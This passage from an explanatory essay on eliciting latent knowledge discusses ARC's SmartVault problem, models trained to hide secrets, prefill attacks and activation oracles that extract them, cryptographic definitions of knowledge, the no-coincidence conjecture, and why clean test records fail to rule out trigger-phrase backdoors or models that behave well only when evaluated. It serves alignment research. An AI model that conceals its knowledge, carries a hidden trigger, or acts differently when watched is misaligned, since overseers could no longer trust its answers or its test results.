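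Adding more rules of logic might exclude the bananas but probably not Alice's opinion. A model that predicts text written by many kinds of people can predict better by representing what each of them believes, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The beliefs of a human judge watching the SmartVault's camera would pass the same tests. Collin Burns has suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features for people to examine each one and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since predicting text from the internet requires representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. They found that probes trained with labels worked well in all of their experiments, but such probes need labels that people can trust, and the SmartVault's owner doesn't have them.

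### Models that keep secrets

More recent experiments use models that demonstrably know something but deny knowing it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction but won't reveal what the instruction says. The third answers questions as though it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

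The researchers assumed that a model must represent a secret internally to use it. They gave a smaller model, the auditor, various kinds of information and asked it to guess the secret. Some of this information came from inside the model keeping the secret, such as the words its middle layers were closest to predicting. The internal information helped when the model was using its secret. It helped much less when the model refused a direct request for the secret, and nearly all methods failed for the secret word.

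According to the necessity argument, a model that gives good hints about "gold" must differ internally from one that gives good hints about "moon". But the same refusal is correct whatever the word is, so a model that refuses does not need to represent the word in its activations, even though the information is still in its weights.

The most effective method, the *prefill attack*, works without examining the model's internals. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. This and a similar trick revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues caution that each model learned its secret in a single round of training, and that secrets that arise over a longer process may be harder to find.

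In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something much closer to ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. They trained it on about a million examples of questions with known answers, such as whether a text is positive in tone or which words come before or after the activations' position. This strategy trains the model on easy questions in the hope that it will also answer hard ones honestly.

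The oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the encoded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, and neither the prompts nor the replies revealed the secrets, so it must have taken at least some information from the activations. This is encouraging, but the oracle still missed the word about four times out of five, and people already knew the secrets.

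An oracle can also report what it knows itself instead of what the monitored model knows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that such readers often do this, and that the transcript of the conversation is enough to solve existing tests for them. An oracle that recognises the topic and fills in the rest from memory is much like the human simulator. The study's own experiments compared an oracle with a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words so that a second network can try to reconstruct the activation from the description. Given the same activation, the two produced descriptions that shared only a minority of their concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, so a concept may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention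 it.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to make use of simulation. They tell the model during training how good its evaluator is, then tell it in use that the evaluator is better than any described in training. In their test, the model had to accept or reject a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. When the answer was wrong, the model received 1 point for rejecting it and *s* points for accepting it. The value of *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described the evaluator accordingly. After training, the researchers described an evaluator with *s* = 0, a value not used in training.

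The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after the same training without descriptions. The first figure is an average over nine runs, and the method worked in six of them and failed in three. Addition is an easy case because the model and the evaluators share the concept of a correct sum. For the SmartVault, the model would have to extrapolate from fallible people to an evaluator who is never fooled, and it might extrapolate only as far as a very careful person.

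### Knowledge as something one can extract

Cryptographers needed a definition of knowledge for protocols in which one party, the *prover*, convinces another, the *verifier*, that it knows a secret without revealing it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff suggested the idea, and *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) gave a definition that repaired flaws in earlier ones. Roughly, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called a *knowledge extractor*, can obtain the secret by interacting with it.

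The example uses two graphs, which are sets of labelled points joined by lines. The prover claims to know a relabelling that turns graph *G₁* into graph *G₂*. It scrambles the labels of *G₁* to make a new graph *H* and sends *H* to the verifier. The verifier picks *G₁* or *G₂* at random and asks how to turn it into *H*. A prover who knows the relabelling can answer either question, but one who doesn't can prepare for only one, and so succeeds half of the time.

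Unlike an ordinary verifier, the extractor can rewind the prover. After receiving *H* and an answer about *G₁*, it returns the prover to the moment when it had just sent *H* and asks about *G₂* instead. Following the first answer from *G₁* to *H*, and then the second in reverse from *H* to *G₂*, gives the secret.

In general, let *p* be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier on a public input *x*, and let κ be the *knowledge error*, the probability of success that the definition allows a prover without the secret. The extractor must find the secret in an expected number of steps of at most

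|*x*|*ᶜ* / (*p* − κ)

where |*x*| is the length of the input and *c* is a constant. For the graphs, κ is ½. A prover who succeeds 75% of the time gives a factor of 4, and one who succeeds 51% of the time gives a factor of 100. Repeating the protocol 20 times reduces the knowledge error to about one in a million. Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, later replaced the limit on expected time with a strict one.

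This definition would settle part of what it means for an AI to know something. The prover can be any function from conversations to replies, so even a lookup table knows the secret if it reliably convinces the verifier. The same extractor has to work for every prover, much as ARC wants one training method that works whatever the predictor's internal structure. Anyone who runs a language model can rewind it, and a prefill attack uses almost the same access, since the auditor supplies the conversation so far, including the model's own part. By this standard, a model that hints at "gold" knows the word if an auditor can efficiently work it out from the hints, whatever the model replies when asked.

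The definition would not help us determine which reporter we have. Anyone can check whether a relabelling turns one graph into another, so we can verify that an extraction succeeded. But if an extractor returns "no" for the diamond, people cannot check the answer in the cases that matter, and the definition gives no way to recognise the true answer it requires. Where people *can* check a yes-or-no answer, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because the extractor could try both answers without consulting the machine.

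Bellare and Goldreich's definition also conflicts with ARC's signs of knowledge for some systems. A predictor might rely on the diamond's absence in a form that no efficient series of queries reveals. ARC could still count that predictor as knowing the diamond is gone, and would want a reporter that reads its internals. Bellare and Goldreich deliberately give the extractor no access to the prover's private information, because they want to capture only the knowledge that the interaction demonstrates.

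Proving that good predictors know a fact in the cryptographic sense requires an extractor that works on all of them. The procedure of Richens and colleagues, which recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices, is such an extractor for agents that reach enough goals. Something similar is possible for the SmartVault, because the auditor chooses which actions to give the predictor. The auditor can add a step to plan B in which a guard walks up to the pedestal and knocks over whatever stands in front of the camera, then look at the predicted footage. The later footage now depends on whether the diamond is there, so premise 2 holds again. This should work for a plan that the search chose without regard to the guard. But if the vault starts rejecting plans that fail the guard's check, the search will favour plans that deceive the guard as well as the camera.

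## Surprising regularities: whether there must be a reason in the weights

If the SmartVault's owner knew why the predictor usually forecasts footage of a diamond, they could reject any plan for which the forecast had a different cause. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the problem of latent knowledge, now works on finding such explanations automatically. In doing so, it assumes that whenever a network's behaviour shows a surprising regularity, something in the network must explain it.

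### From the digits of π to random circuits

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved. For example, they believe that each digit makes up 10% of the decimal expansion of π. If 3 made up 11%, they would expect an explanation, and there is no sign of one. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* is that every apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The reason need not be a proof. For instance, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians had a convincing informal explanation for this when their only proof still assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

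The principle is too vague to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center formulated a precise version in 2023 and published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. This version concerns *reversible circuits*, which can be run backwards because every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. A circuit *C* turns each string of 3*n* bits into a string of 3*n* bits. It has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

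The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, the verifier, which receives a circuit *C* and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit *C* with property *P*, some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

ARC suggests building a random circuit from *n*² layers. Each layer randomly assigns the 3*n* wires to *n* gates, and each gate performs a randomly chosen one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

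### How unlikely the property is

Suppose that a random circuit shuffles the strings as thoroughly as a random permutation would. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(−*n*) of producing an output that does too. We should therefore expect 2*ⁿ* violating inputs, and the chance of having none is roughly

(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2*ⁿ*)

| *n* | Inputs ending in *n* zeros | Expected violations | Chance of none |
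|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 8 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | about 10⁶ | 1,024 | about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ |
| 20 | about 10¹² | about 10⁶ | about 10^(−455,000) |

For *n* = 20, there are fewer than 10^(70,000) circuits of the kind ARC describes, so we would not expect any to have the property by chance. Yet some do. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones. The reason is obvious here, and the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some reason for it.

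ARC chose this property after rejecting simpler ones. It had considered circuits with a single output bit that always output 1. But many random circuits give the same output for every input, so this would not be a coincidence, and a verifier could check it without advice by trying a few random inputs. An even earlier version, about graphs with far too many triangles, was true but uninteresting.

### Less than a proof

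The 1% allowance for error makes the conjecture much weaker than one that required proofs. Any logical formula can be turned into a reversible circuit that divides its input into three blocks of *n* bits. The circuit treats the first block as a setting of the formula's variables, and flips every bit of the last block unless that setting makes the formula true. An input that ends in *n* zeros keeps them only if its first block satisfies the formula, so the circuit has property *P* exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. A verifier that accepted exactly the circuits with property *P* would provide a short, checkable proof for every unsatisfiable formula. That would imply NP = coNP, meaning that "no" answers have short proofs whenever "yes" answers do. Most complexity theorists, and ARC itself, don't think the two are equal.

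The verifier in the conjecture can instead accept any unusual structure that *might* give a circuit the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. There are 2*ⁿ* inputs to the scrambled part that end in *n* zeros, so we expect one violation, and the chance of none is about 1/*e*, or 37%. The verifier must accept the 37% of these circuits that have the property. If it can't distinguish them from the rest, it can accept them all, even though 63% lack the property. The conjecture permits this because random circuits almost never leave the first *n* bits alone. So even a valid reason, in this sense, does not guarantee that the regularity holds.

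If the conjecture is true, every circuit with the property has a short structural explanation that a fast algorithm can check. (Strictly, the advice only has to make the verifier behave correctly, whether or not it describes the circuit's structure.) But the conjecture provides no way to find the explanation, and finding it might take exponentially long. The conjecture also does not imply that people could understand the explanation. ARC wants to feed explanations into automated calculations, and expects that the explanation of a neural network could be as large and incomprehensible as the network.

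### Evidence for and against

Nobody has settled the conjecture, and it may be impossible to settle. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) points out that a refutation would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. This is because if NP were equal to coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they cannot rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Someone could still find a verifier that appears to work.

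There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. In the discussion below *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher reports that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure in experiments. The researcher acknowledges that this doesn't settle the question for large circuits, and that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* also leans towards the view that it is false. The paper shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a version in which the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to the highest possible figure, though the verifier may become much slower.

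One critic argued that most truths about computation are arbitrary and have no shorter explanation than "we checked it". ARC replied that the principle allows for ordinary luck. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen for no reason. The principle applies only when a coincidence is far too unlikely to be explained by the number of candidates. This answers the objection about arbitrary facts, but it gives no reason to think that every outrageous coincidence has a *short* explanation.

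A harder case comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025 and describes his doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of four, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for this. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of size 668 is about 10^(−200,000). *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) nevertheless reports that Levent Alpöge and others, working with Claude, found examples for size 668 and every other size up to 2,000 that had lacked one. These examples make the general statement more plausible, but they don't explain why it would hold for every size. ARC is therefore committed to the view that the statement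 is either false or has a simple explanation that nobody has found.

### From circuits to neural networks

Random circuits are only a stand-in for neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that would be a closer match. A network whose outputs on different inputs tend to be alike would be unsuitable, because its regularities would be unsurprising. Between layers, a network applies an operation called the *activation function* to each number. Using an approximation for very wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson showed that outputs on different inputs become nearly independent as layers are added exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.40,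 so it meets this condition only if that amount is subtracted from its output.

They then proposed a version of the conjecture for random networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs. The property is that none of the 2*ⁿ* inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose *n* numbers are all negative. As stated, this property is not rare. Each input has a 2^(−*n*) chance of violating it, so we expect one violation per network. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks have no violations, so no verifier could accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks. Checking only half of the output numbers would fix this, because we would then expect 2^(*n*/2) violations.

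Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true. If ARC's conjecture is true, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviours come with detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models.

For ARC, the surprising regularity is that a trained network predicts its training data far better than a random one. Matolcsi objected that part of the reason is outside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights only record the pattern. An explanation must therefore accept some facts as given. But if it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as given, it would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may accept.

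Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, answered in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation should assume only simple facts about the data and derive everything else. It takes very few parameters to record that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a reasonable way to decide what an explanation may assume, but ARC has not yet tested it.

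In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a network is done by training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

### Estimating behaviour from weights

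The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has set itself a measurable goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that every network has a short explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation suggests an average of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. ARC's algorithm would use 1 for those 100 inputs and still use 0 for the rest, because it has no structural reason to treat the rest as similar.

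This caution helps us estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to observe the catastrophe once. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately with about a million inputs and multiply the results.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves the goal for wide networks with random weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of layers without attention. The algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of each layer from those of the layer before, without ever running the network. For example, if a number is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus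 gives its average after ReLU as 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

At a fixed depth and a given accuracy, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. It could also sometimes estimate, to within 30%, probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to measure with similar computation. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas.

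These successes are weak evidence that trained networks have explanations, because random weights contain no learned regularities to explain. In a trained network, the complicated correlations that the algorithm ignores may be the ones that matter. The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on one model in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models, even though that model has only 432 parameters.

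### What a clean test record rules out

Property *P* is an absence of bad outputs, and testing is a very poor way to detect it. For *n* = 100, a typical random circuit has about 10³⁰ violating inputs among the roughly 10⁶⁰ inputs that end in 100 zeros. Testing a million of these inputs at random has about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of finding a violation, so the results will almost certainly be the same as for a circuit with no violations.

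In general, suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and we test it on *N* inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

If a system passes *N* tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/*N*, because a system with a higher rate would pass all *N* tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

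| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

If a failure must not happen even once in a billion uses, we would need about three billion tests without a failure to bound the *expected* number of failures in those billion uses at one.

The rule also applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. If a model misbehaves whenever a request contains a particular phrase, and the phrase never occurs in the test distribution, the failure rate on that distribution is zero, and more tests of the same kind would only confirm it. The same problem arises if a model can recognise tests. Christiano writes that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them, and that a model which simply wanted to be deployed widely would behave well in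 every evaluation. Testers can search for failures instead of drawing inputs at random, but an unsuccessful search is little evidence about inputs it would not have reached. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could even build two models that differ on some inputs but that no feasible amount of testing could tell apart.

A test record tells us so little about a model's internals because it specifies the model's behavior on only *N* inputs. The museum doorkeeper needed two internal states because he had to be right on every possible day. If an inspector checks him on only ten evenings, he can pass with a list of ten answers. Likewise, we can take any model that passes *N* tests and change its answer on one untested input. The changed model has the same record, so the record can't show that a model has any internal property that only one of the two has. Limits on size rule out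 large lookup tables but don't help much here, because a network needs very few extra parameters to respond differently to a single phrase.

The no-coincidence principle doesn't help either, because a perfect record is surprising only for a model that fails often. A model that fails on one in a billion inputs has a 99.9% chance of passing all of a million random tests, so its perfect record needs no special explanation.
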